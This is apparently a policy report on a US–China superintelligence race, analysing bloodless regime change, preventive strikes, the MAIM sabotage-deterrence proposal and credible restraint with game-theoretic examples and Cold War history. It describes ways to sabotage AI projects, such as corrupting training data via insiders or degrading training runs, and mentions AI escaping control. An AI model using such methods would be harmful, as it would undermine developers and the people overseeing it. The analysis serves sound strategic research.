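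This supports Alexander's "use it right away", but only if failure is harmless. Suppose a failed attempt has a good chance of starting a nuclear war, so that the leading state would expect it to cost ten times the whole stake. Acting with $k$ at 0.02 is then worth

$$0.95-0.05\times 10-0.02=0.43$$

which is less than 0.568. It would need to be more than 96 percent sure of success before acting made sense.

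The need for secrecy, however, favors acting over threatening. Fearon explains that before the war of 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia of its strength by describing how it planned to win, because the description would have helped the Russians prepare. A state with superintelligence would have the same problem, but worse. If it tried to prove that it could turn the garrison in the capital by naming the officers it would use, the government would arrest them immediately. So it might be able to overthrow a government but unable to use that ability as a bargaining threat. It could demonstrate the ability on a smaller country first, but every other government would then start looking for signs of the same methods at home.

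Surprise would also matter once both states had the technology. Fearon compares this kind of danger to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't lead them to cooperate, because the loser of the first round is dead. He shows that no peace enforces itself if going first raises a side's probability of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. That threshold is 40 percentage points when each side's cost is 0.2, but only 4 points when each side's cost is 0.02. Fearon doubts that leaders have often been in this extreme case. Even in July 1914, when they exaggerated the advantage of striking first, they didn't reason that war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats agreed.

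Powell also describes a simpler temptation. A state that keeps the peace by deterrence has to pay for its forces every year, perhaps forever, and may prefer to remove the threat if it expects that to cost less. At a discount rate of 5 percent, spending 1 percent of a country's income on a rivalry every year forever is equivalent to spending about a fifth of one year's income today. A government might expect a bloodless takeover to cost less than that.

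The takeover would give the leading state the security it wanted only if it ended the rivalry. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise theories that attribute war to promises states can't trust, because these theories don't explain how fighting solves that problem unless one state destroys the other. Regime change would remove the leaders whose promises nobody trusted, but an elected government in Beijing would inherit the same laboratories and engineers, and it might want a superintelligence just as much as the Party did. The leading state would then have to close the Chinese programme as well, or do without that security.

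### Whose costs count?

So far this report has treated each state as a single player with a single cost. Fearon makes the same simplification, although he notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs, and he thinks this is very important in practice. The simplification doesn't work for a bloodless takeover, because the costs fall so unevenly.

The rulers of the target state lose power however few people die, and they may also lose their freedom and their money. For them, the takeover is about as bad as a defeat in war. The population may lose very little, and it gains if the old government was brutal and the new one is better.

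In the worked example, war now was worth 0.30 to the trailing state and peace at most 0.163, but those are the values for whoever makes the decision. Ordinary Chinese citizens might rank the options the other way round, since a war over data centres could kill many of them and a change of government might kill none. A dictatorship doesn't need their consent, so it could fight a preventive war in their name against something that mainly threatens the Politburo.

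The rulers' fear can also make a deal easier to reach. In the $100 example, suppose that fighting costs the attacker $1 but would cost the ruler $40, because he expects to end up in prison. The attacker will then accept anything above $49, and the ruler will give up to $90. That leaves a wide range of possible deals, even though an overthrow costs the attacker almost nothing. A frightened ruler may give up his AI programme to stay in office, provided he believes that the other side will then leave him alone.

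Making regime change bloodless affects a leader's decision only if the leader cares about foreign lives. A president who would have refused to kill a million Russians loses her main reason for refusing, but nothing changes for one who never cared about Russian lives and is held back only by fear of retaliation.

Leaders may also have private reasons to act. In a second model, Powell divides a state into a ruling faction and an opposition, and assumes that winning a conflict raises the ruling faction's chance of staying in power. That faction may then prefer to fight even when a bargain would be better for the country. Powell notes that there would be no fighting if the state were a single actor. Suppose the ruling faction gets 80 percent of the benefits of whatever the state holds, and the opposition gets 20 percent. A takeover attempt has a 95 percent chance of success and raises the ruling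 faction's chance of staying in power from 50 to 60 percent. By Powell's formula, no deal satisfies both the ruling faction and the rival state if the conflict destroys less than about 10 percent of what is at stake. A bloodless takeover might fall below that threshold, though a war between great powers would destroy far more.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Alexander's argument can be tested against the four years when America was the only country with the atomic bomb. America bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within a month of the first test explosion, but it was already at war with Japan. It has not used the bomb in war since, even in the years before the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

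Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds that von Neumann's idea of preventive war was widespread among American officers. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a senior member of the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, strongly advocated it in a secret memo. In December 1947 the board itself recommended that America revise its traditional idea of aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked this recommendation for President Truman's attention and did not try to discredit it. They told him the decision was political and his to make.

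Truman never made preventive war official policy. In his memoirs he called the idea foolish and wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns against reading too much into this, because Truman was interpreting the 1940s in light of a later doctrine of deterrence. In the 1940s American planners thought mainly about how to win an atomic war.

American military planners weren't confident that they could defeat the Soviet Union, although Alexander writes that a country with the only nuclear weapons wins every conflict automatically. In mid-1947 America had only about a dozen bombs. It had more by 1949, when the Joint Chiefs received the Harmon Report, a study of what would happen if America attacked 70 Soviet cities. The report predicted that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but that it might also unify the Soviet people and make them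 more willing to fight. According to Holloway, the next emergency war plan included the conclusion that such an attack wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union. Early post-war studies also found that the Red Army could easily overrun much of Western Europe.

The fullest surviving argument against preventive war is in *NSC 68*, a secret report that State and Defense Department officials prepared for Truman in April 1950. It accepts that America could strike a powerful atomic blow, but estimates that this wouldn't make the Kremlin give in and would probably lead to a long war that ruined Western Europe. It adds that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and "morally corrosive", that people in allied countries would doubt that the war was just, and that victory would bring America little closer to winning the ideological conflict. The report also rules out the lesser step of threatening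 an attack, since America was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements.

Some of the loudest calls for war came after America's nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that America should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. This timing is some evidence that a leading state would not use its advantage right away. But while the monopoly lasted, hardly anyone in Washington expected it to end soon. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A government that knew its rival was three months behind would feel more pressure than Truman did.

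In the same years, the Truman administration readily used methods that cost less. It secretly financed the Christian Democrats before the Italian election of April 1948, which they won comfortably. That June a presidential directive authorised propaganda, sabotage and support for underground resistance in hostile countries, as long as the government could plausibly deny its part. In 1949 the CIA began trying to overthrow the Albanian government, and that September it parachuted its first agents into Soviet Ukraine. O'Rourke counts more than ten covert attempts at regime change for every overt one over the whole Cold War, which fits the same pattern.

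This record is better evidence for the temptation claim than America's decision not to bomb its rival. A democratic government rejected a bloody way of removing that rival and, almost at once, tried subversion where it thought it could act cheaply and in secret. It was more cautious towards the Soviet Union than towards Albania. The covert operations also killed people, but most of the dead were exiles and local people whose deaths hardly anyone in America heard about.

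### If nobody had to die

Only some of Truman's reasons depended on killing.

| Reason for refusing in 1945–1950 | Would it survive if the method killed nobody? |
|---|---|
| Bombing wouldn't make the Kremlin give in | Yes, as doubt about whether the new method works |
| The Red Army could take Western Europe | Yes, and a nuclear rival could do worse if the attempt failed |
| Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant | Mostly not, especially if they never found out |
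| Allies would doubt that the war was just | Partly, since they might fear the same treatment |
| Victory wouldn't settle the ideological conflict | No, if citizens came to support the new government |
| The Soviet bomb seemed years away | No, if the rival is known to be months behind |

The fifth reason may even be an argument for acting. *NSC 68* concludes that the only sure victory is to build up the strength of the free world so as to "bring about an internal change in the Soviet system". American planners hoped for this over a long period. A bloodless regime change would have offered them the goal they had already chosen, without the war they wanted to avoid.

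The two practical reasons for not attacking, about whether the attack would work and what the other side would do if it failed, hold up best if the attack is bloodless. They also seem to have weighed heavily at the time, though nobody can say how much, because a government that thinks an attack both wrong and unwise never has to find out which objection would have been enough by itself. If the moral objection mattered most, Alexander is right that bloodlessness would change a great deal. If the military objections mattered most, bloodlessness would change less, and a leader would still want to know what would happen to the other side's missiles.

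### The moral arguments

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a peace campaigner, was the best-known advocate of using the atomic monopoly on moral grounds. In the late 1940s he argued that America should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. He thought the alternative was a world with two nuclear powers and eventually a far worse war. In a 1959 television interview he said that he didn't repent of this. He had hoped the Soviet leaders would give way, but accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to carry it out. Matthews and Anderson similarly argued that starting a war then would prevent a worse attack later.

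Superintelligence makes Russell's case easier to defend, because carrying out the threat would no longer mean slaughtering cities. Concern for foreign lives, which once held a president back, might then make a president feel obliged to act. If the rival government jails and kills its own citizens, and if two hostile superintelligences might start a catastrophic war, leaving that government in power also harms people.

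Few people who expect a decisive advantage say publicly that the leading state would use it to replace a rival regime. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with a superintelligence could easily neutralise its opponents. According to the paper, some proponents want to avoid a disabling strike or the threat of one. Aschenbrenner, for example, would wait until America was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal that left its regime in place. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. This position is moral as well as diplomatic, but it depends on China believing the promise.

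Russell's forecast is a reason to be cautious about the case for use. Two nuclear powers faced each other for 40 years without fighting a nuclear war, and the Soviet regime fell with very few deaths. One good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was small, and in the Cuban crisis of 1962 it plainly wasn't. But in the 1940s intelligent people were sure that waiting would end in disaster, and if they had got their way, they would have killed a great many people to prevent something that never happened.

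Some objections to toppling a government apply even without bloodshed. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who are given their freedom by foreigners will not keep it for long, because they lack the habits and the will to defend it. His argument is partly a prediction, and West Germany and Japan after 1945 are evidence against it, though both had lost a terrible war and spent years under occupation. Mill's point is harder to dismiss when a superintelligence has engineered the uprising, since the protesters may have wanted something quite different from what the state controlling it wants.

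Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that no state should forcibly interfere in the constitution of another. Even in wartime, he wanted to forbid assassination and inciting the enemy's subjects to treason, because such methods would make it impossible for the two sides to trust each other in a later peace. Most plans for a bloodless overthrow rely mainly on inciting treason. Other governments, some with nuclear weapons, would see the overthrow and have reason to distrust the state behind it, even if, as defenders of these plans could answer, there were no enemy left to make peace with.

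## What a trailing state would do

In Alexander's example, Chinese leaders who are three months behind can give up or do something like bomb American data centres. They could also speed up their own programme, steal the American one, sabotage it or look for a deal. Most of these options work only if leaders recognise the danger early, when they have less evidence that it is real.

### Why a race might invite an attack

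Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks the race is worth running should also expect a rival to attack the leader. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, Chinese leaders will see an American project much as Americans would see a Chinese one. They also can't wait until it is finished, because they couldn't resist a decisive advantage once the United States had it.

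Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then America would have no one to race against. America might hide its progress, but that is unlikely because the project needs so much electricity and so many chips and researchers. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough that an attack wasn't worth the risk, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

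A war with America could be more likely to destroy the Chinese government than an American superintelligence would be. Katzke and Futerman answer that Chinese leaders might expect a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, to stay limited. They cite a war game about the race, in which the states that fall behind regularly end up fighting. This is weak evidence about what real leaders would do, because the players of a war game don't risk their own cities.

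The argument works best against people who want to race, because it borrows their assumptions. It doesn't show that anyone in Beijing shares them.

### Giving in, speeding up and stealing

Giving in needs no early warning, since a government can do it on the last day. It makes most sense for a country with little or no AI programme. It would do little to help a ruling party that fears losing office, unless the leading state wants something less than the party's removal. A party that closed its AI laboratories would also give up the AI that might have helped it detect a plot.

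Speeding up is easier to choose, even for leaders who think it dangerous. In an example by Katzke and Futerman, a state believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which could kill everyone. It also believes that if it holds back, its rival has a 20 percent chance of building one. If it considers being at the rival's mercy as bad as extinction, it will build. Their example is about America, but a Chinese leader could reason the same way. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game in which both sides have reason to speed up until they have a way to coordinate.

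Speeding up works for a trailing state only if it has the chips to catch up. Speeding up may also frighten the leading state into going faster.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the conclusion of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". America has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could still start racing if it hears often enough that a race is on. But a government that expected an American machine to overthrow it within a few years would presumably be doing more about it, at least in secret, so Chinese leaders either don't expect this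 or are hiding their fear.

A trailing state that stole the leading state's work would also learn how far the leader had got. Soviet spies copied the Manhattan Project's work and tracked its progress. Today spies would want a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

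Stolen weights go out of date, so a model stolen a month too early might be no help against its successor. The trailing state would also have to steal the weights before the superintelligence starts guarding them. If it has fewer chips than the leader, it can run fewer copies.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leading state, in which security that stops rivals from keeping up by stealing its work also gives them more reason to attack. Strict security also tends to concentrate the project in a few places, where one strike could destroy it. A leak that ends the leading state's advantage might therefore prevent an attack.

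### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeded, and that the threat of sabotage should deter anyone from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

In their account, a state that felt threatened would start by spying. It might then pay or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performed poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so some of this damage would look like bad luck. If that failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres wouldn't stop a disloyal engineer from sabotaging the training,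 and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests this proposal against conditions for successful deterrence. Two of these are that the other side can't reach its goal without crossing a red line, and that the state making the threat can see when that happens. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without humans. He expects this stage to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis thinks it may go faster, and that this line leaves very little room for error in any case. Each new model also helps researchers a little more than the last, so there may never be a day when a rival can say that the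 line has been crossed.

Inspections would make it easier to tell whether the line had been crossed, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and the state would be making this threat so that it could see the activity.

He also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers who discover the damage can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis knows, America and China constantly sabotage each other and both projects slow down, but he has yet to see one halted. Rendall and colleagues also cite a post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled *Mutual sabotage of AI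 probably won't work*.

However, a state that is only slightly behind may not need to stop the leader. Let the leading state be $T$ months from superintelligence and its rival $T+3$. Sabotage that cuts the leading state's speed by a fraction $s$ brings the two level when

$$\frac{T}{1-s}=T+3,\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{3}{T+3}$$

If the trailing state is three months behind, it can draw level by slowing the leading state by 20 percent with a year to go, 50 percent with three months to go, or 75 percent with one month to go. Sabotage is therefore most useful early, when nobody can be sure that either side will succeed. It also has to be one-sided to close the gap. If each state slows the other by 20 percent with a year to go, the leading state takes 15 months and its rival almost 19, so the gap grows from three months to almost four. The leading state would probably also have the better hackers,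 as it does in *AI 2027*.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. One point in its favour is that a threat can deter without being certain. Even Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might give up a project they thought rivals were very likely to wreck, however large the potential prize. But he thinks fear of losing the race could just as easily make them reckless, and that the threat of a delay won't deter a state that expects to dominate the world. Rivals might have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

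His alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But such a line would also delay many uses of AI that threaten nobody.

### Bombing the data centres

A strike would be much harder to mistake for bad luck. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines when a state might attempt one. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans and so could arrive before superintelligence. A later RAND report builds on the same approach. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main considerations: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, whether force would prevent it, what the drawbacks of force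 would be, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be quick and the first state to build AGI will stay ahead.

Most of this depends on beliefs. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, points out that people who advise governments may make war more likely if they convince leaders that AI will soon be immensely powerful, but leaders will be unprepared if they keep quiet. He doesn't think the usual answer, that it's always better to inform people, fully settles the matter.

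The report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that an attack seems more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This complicates Alexander's warning, because the state more likely to attack first may be the one that is ahead. The finding makes some sense, since by then the leading state would know what its system could do, while its rival would still be guessing. A government that is catching up therefore has to worry about military attack as well as plots, and may want to hide how close it is.

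History mostly supports the RAND judgement that war is unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They didn't, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it tested its first bomb in 1964. The best-known air strikes on nuclear facilities, in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, all hit countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on American data centres would hit a country with thousands.

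Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or America going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". They add that leaders with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Such disbelief leaves them badly prepared for an AI that escapes control, but also less likely to start a war over one.

Their doubts have limits. America risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba, and China might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority, especially if it could see that American AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Even a groundless fear of losing its deterrent could make a state quicker to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also point to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give both sides another reason to fight over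 the island. But destroying Taiwan's chip factories would not affect the chips already running in America, so it would be a poor way to stop a project in its last few months.

Whether a strike would work depends partly on how the leading state builds its data centres. The RAND report recommends dispersing and hardening them and adding spare capacity, reasoning that nobody will start a war for an attack that is likely to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want states to agree not to fortify data centres, because a project that nobody could disable would be free to seek dominance. They compare this agreement to the 1972 treaty in which America and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They would also keep data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

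Each position seems reasonable for a different stage. Once a project is safe from attack, a rival gains little by attacking it. But while the leading state is still building its defenses, the rival can see that it is losing its last chance to strike. Since the construction would take years, this dangerous period could last longer than the race.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that America concentrate on surviving the transition instead of trying to win it or slow it down. America would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A trailing state could try something similar, but to resist subversion it would have to protect the loyalty of its officials and soldiers, which physical fortifications can't do.

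### Seeking a deal

Katzke and Futerman believe that a deal is possible because the race is so dangerous for everyone. They describe it as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
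| Race | 2 | 1 |

If $q$ is the probability that the other side will hold back, holding back is worth $10q$ and racing is worth $2q+(1-q)$. Holding back is therefore better when

$$10q>q+1,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\tfrac{1}{9}$$

A government would need to be only a little more than 11 percent confident that its rival won't race. This encouraging result depends on the 2 in the bottom row, which makes winning the race alone much worse than nobody racing. Katzke and Futerman chose such a low value because of the dangers of war, of losing control of the AI, and of giving whoever controls it too much power at home. Someone who thinks the winner could safely and easily replace a hostile government would choose a higher value. At 9, the required confidence rises to 50 percent. Above 10, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

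So the prospect of bloodless regime change makes a deal harder to reach in this model, even if nobody attempts it. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI to a game-theoretic model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

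A trailing state has the most to bargain with early on, while it can still catch up or do serious damage. If it waits for proof that the leading state is about to succeed, it may have nothing left to trade. To make a deal, it would also have to trust the leading state to keep its word.

### War without guns

Chinese and Russian leaders have long described foreign-backed regime change as a kind of attack. In November 1989, two weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, Deng Xiaoping told Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, that Western countries were staging "a third world war without guns". He meant that they were trying to move socialist countries towards capitalism through "peaceful evolution". In a 2015 white paper on military strategy, the Chinese government wrote that anti-China forces had "never given up their attempt to instigate a 'color revolution' in this country". The term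 refers to the protest movements that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005.

Similarly, Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists political movements funded and directed from abroad among the features of modern military conflict, and its 2015 national security strategy lists the incitement of colour revolutions as a threat to the state. In February 2022, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin said in a joint statement that their countries "oppose colour revolutions".

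Both governments have begun to connect this fear with AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs". In November 2025 Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that generative models could influence people's values and view of the world, and that Russia must not depend critically on foreign ones. These statements are about propaganda and dependence, and in them neither government accuses America of building a superintelligence to carry out a coup.

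Anyone in Beijing who wanted to make that accusation could find material in American writing. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as an example of what would worry the Chinese and Russian states. Many Americans think of 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but the Chinese Communist Party sees it as the year a ruling party like itself lost power. A Chinese intelligence officer could also point to the Party's fall in *AI 2027*.

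Leaders can have this fear even if they also have the doubts that make a preventive strike unlikely. A Politburo member who thinks superintelligence is science fiction may still be sure that the CIA wants to overthrow the Party. He only has to believe that AI will make the CIA somewhat better at overthrowing governments, and he can point to real operations, such as the AI-generated posts that urged Iranians to rise up in 2025.

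Subversion is also much harder to rule out than an invasion. Satellites can detect tanks massing at a border and new missile silos. They can detect data centres too, but not whether those are running customer service, drug research or a plot against the Politburo. The first signs of a plot may be a strike, a rumour or a general's quarrel with his superior, all of which also happen without foreign interference.

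Consider leaders who start out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is preparing to move against them. They look for evidence and find nothing. If preparations for an invasion would have shown up 95 percent of the time, and there are no false alarms, the chance that they are under way falls to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.05}{0.3\times0.05+0.7}\approx0.02$$

If the rival is instead preparing subversion, which their agents would have noticed only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to

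$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7}\approx0.26$$

The detection rates are only illustrative, but they show how an innocent rival can remain under almost as much suspicion as before. A state with no plan to overthrow anyone, and no AI able to do it, would look about the same from outside as one that was nearly ready. In their essays on the race, Kreps and colleagues consider whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If the fear is of subversion, this period could be very long, because the ambiguity doesn't have to end when the AI arrives.

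This kind of threat is also a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones. Inspectors might be able to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous new model, but they would find it harder to tell what messages an existing model was sending to Chinese colonels.

So far, though, neither government has gone to war with America over fear of subversion. China spent the decades after Deng's warning trading with the countries he accused. Both governments have responded mainly by tightening control at home through censorship, surveillance and limits on foreign organisations. Russia has also used force in weaker neighbouring countries. It called the fall of Ukraine's president in 2014 a foreign-backed coup and seized Crimea. In January 2022, after Russian troops helped Kazakhstan's government put down an uprising, Putin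 said that Russia and its allies would not allow colour revolutions. In both cases Russia used force in the country where the uprising took place rather than against the power it suspected of being behind it.

A trailing state that feared a hostile superintelligence would probably begin the same way. It could block foreign chatbots, watch its officers more closely and remove those it distrusted. This costs far less than a war, but it can backfire. An officer who expects to be arrested whatever he does loses less by joining a coup, so a purge may lower $c$, which protects the government in the global game.

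A strike would be more tempting against superintelligence than against earlier means of subversion. China and Russia could not have ended foreign broadcasts, exile groups and secret money by bombing anything in America. A superintelligence would run in a limited number of data centres, many with known addresses, so frightened leaders would have a target. They would also have a deadline, because AI companies and forecasters keep publishing dates by which it might exist. But they would still have to attack a nuclear-armed country over an uprising that hadn't happened, which no government has yet done.

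## Whether a promise not to use it could be believed

A trailing state would have little reason to bomb data centres if it believed that the leading state would leave its government alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) work out how America might convince its rivals of this. America would promise not to engage in *trampling*, their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. They think it is far from clear that AI could give anyone such an advantage, but rivals might still fear it.

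A promise not to trample China could still leave America free to bring down the Communist Party, because a country can survive the fall of its regime, as Hungary did when communist rule ended there in 1989. Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to accept this distinction between the country and the Party. A 2011 government white paper lists China's political system among the country's core interests, alongside sovereignty and territorial integrity. To reassure them, America would have to promise to leave the Party in power, which an American president would find much harder to say in public.

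Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve America, though some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. They reason that a preventive war against a near-equal would do America extreme harm even if America won. They add that during the Cold War America sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

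Chinese leaders wouldn't have to be certain of American intentions. In Patell and Guest's model, a trailing state counts peace as zero, loses $c$ if it fights now, and loses $V_B$ if the other side later tramples it. If it puts the chance of trampling at $p$, waiting costs it $pV_B$ on average, so it prefers to wait as long as

$$p\le\frac{c}{V_B}$$

Suppose war would cost it 20 and trampling 100. It will then tolerate a 20 percent chance of trampling.

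The chance that America will use a decisive advantage against China depends on whether such an advantage is possible, whether America will get one, and whether it would then use it against China. Suppose Chinese leaders will attack if they think the overall chance is above 20 percent. If they put the three figures at 50, 60 and 80 percent, the overall chance is 24 percent and they attack. If American reassurance lowers only the last figure, to 60 percent, the overall chance is 18 percent and they wait, even though they still think America would probably use a decisive advantage against them. The numbers are invented, but they show that reassurance doesn't have to be as convincing when Chinese leaders doubt that America will get a decisive advantage. If they were certain that America was about to get one, America would have to lower the last figure to 20 percent to prevent an attack.

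The promise also doesn't have to last forever, because a state that expects to catch up within a few years only needs to believe it will hold until then.

### Why a dominant state might not keep its word

One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest describe is the *power shift problem*, in which a penalty large enough to restrain America today might be trivial once it had superintelligence. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine equal to 1 percent of today's national income would be only 0.1 percent of the new total. Other countries could threaten to stop trading with America, but it might no longer need their trade. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, since the stronger side would have very little to fear.

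The *type shift problem* is that a state's intentions can change. Most models of signalling give a state a fixed "type", which here means how much its leaders would want to dominate a rival, but elections can replace those leaders with others who have different intentions. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and George W. Bush's government restored diplomatic relations with him. In 2011, under Barack Obama, American aircraft took part in the air campaign that helped rebels overthrow him.

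Donald Trump told Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things." The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump has two years left in office.

Leaders who stay in office may change too. Nobody in government has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring, so Patell and Guest expect rivals to assume the worst about how that power would change the people who hold it. In the example, suppose Chinese leaders are sure that America will get the advantage and that its present leaders mean well. They should still attack if they see more than a 20 percent chance that those leaders will become aggressive or hand over to others who are.

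### Costs that an aggressive state would pay too

A bare promise is what game theorists call cheap talk. A government loses nothing by making it, so one that plans to break it will make it as readily as one that plans to keep it. Costly signals are meant to solve this problem. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of these signals, which is based on when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

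| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does trampling change what it pays? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Loss of reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now | No | Money already spent on safeguards |
| Instalment | Later | No | Yearly upkeep of those safeguards |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it gets the money back only if it keeps its word | A deposit with a third party |

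The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* prove that sunk costs are a poor way to make such a promise believable. Suppose trampling is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive leading state and nothing to a restrained one, and either type loses $c$ if its rival starts a preventive war. Let $V_D=100$ and $c=20$, and suppose the rival will hold off only if the leading state first spends 15 on a gesture of goodwill.

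A restrained state pays 15 because a war would cost it 20. An aggressive state also pays, dominates its rival later, and ends up with $100-15=85$. Since both pay, the rival cannot tell which kind of state it faces. Raising the cost to 25 makes matters worse, because the restrained state would then rather fight, while the aggressive one would still pay and come out 75 ahead. In general, a restrained state will pay at most $c$ and an aggressive one up to $V_D+c$, so no cost deters only the aggressive one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

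A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise works differently. If the penalty is $m$, an aggressive state gains $100-m$ by trampling and nothing by holding back, so it holds back once $m$ reaches 100. A restrained state can agree to any penalty because it never expects to pay. The rival still can't tell which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. (An aggressive state that feared its rival catching up more than it feared war might refuse to accept a large enough penalty, and the refusal would give it away.)

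It is hard to find anyone who could impose a penalty of 100 on a dominant state. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if America gained by it. Governments usually hold one another to account because they will have to deal with each other again, but a state with a decisive advantage might not care. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have been admired, but probably not enough.

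The penalty for breaking a promise is smaller still with subversion, because the state faces it only if somebody finds out. In October 1962 President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. America never invaded, but in June 1963 Kennedy approved a new CIA programme of sabotage there. An invasion would have publicly broken his promise, whereas the sabotage fell outside its wording and he could deny it.

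### Removing the option

America could instead make trampling impossible, or nearly so, through what Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, or that have them but refuse to use them even if a president orders it. A rival confident in such a guarantee would no longer need to fear American intentions.

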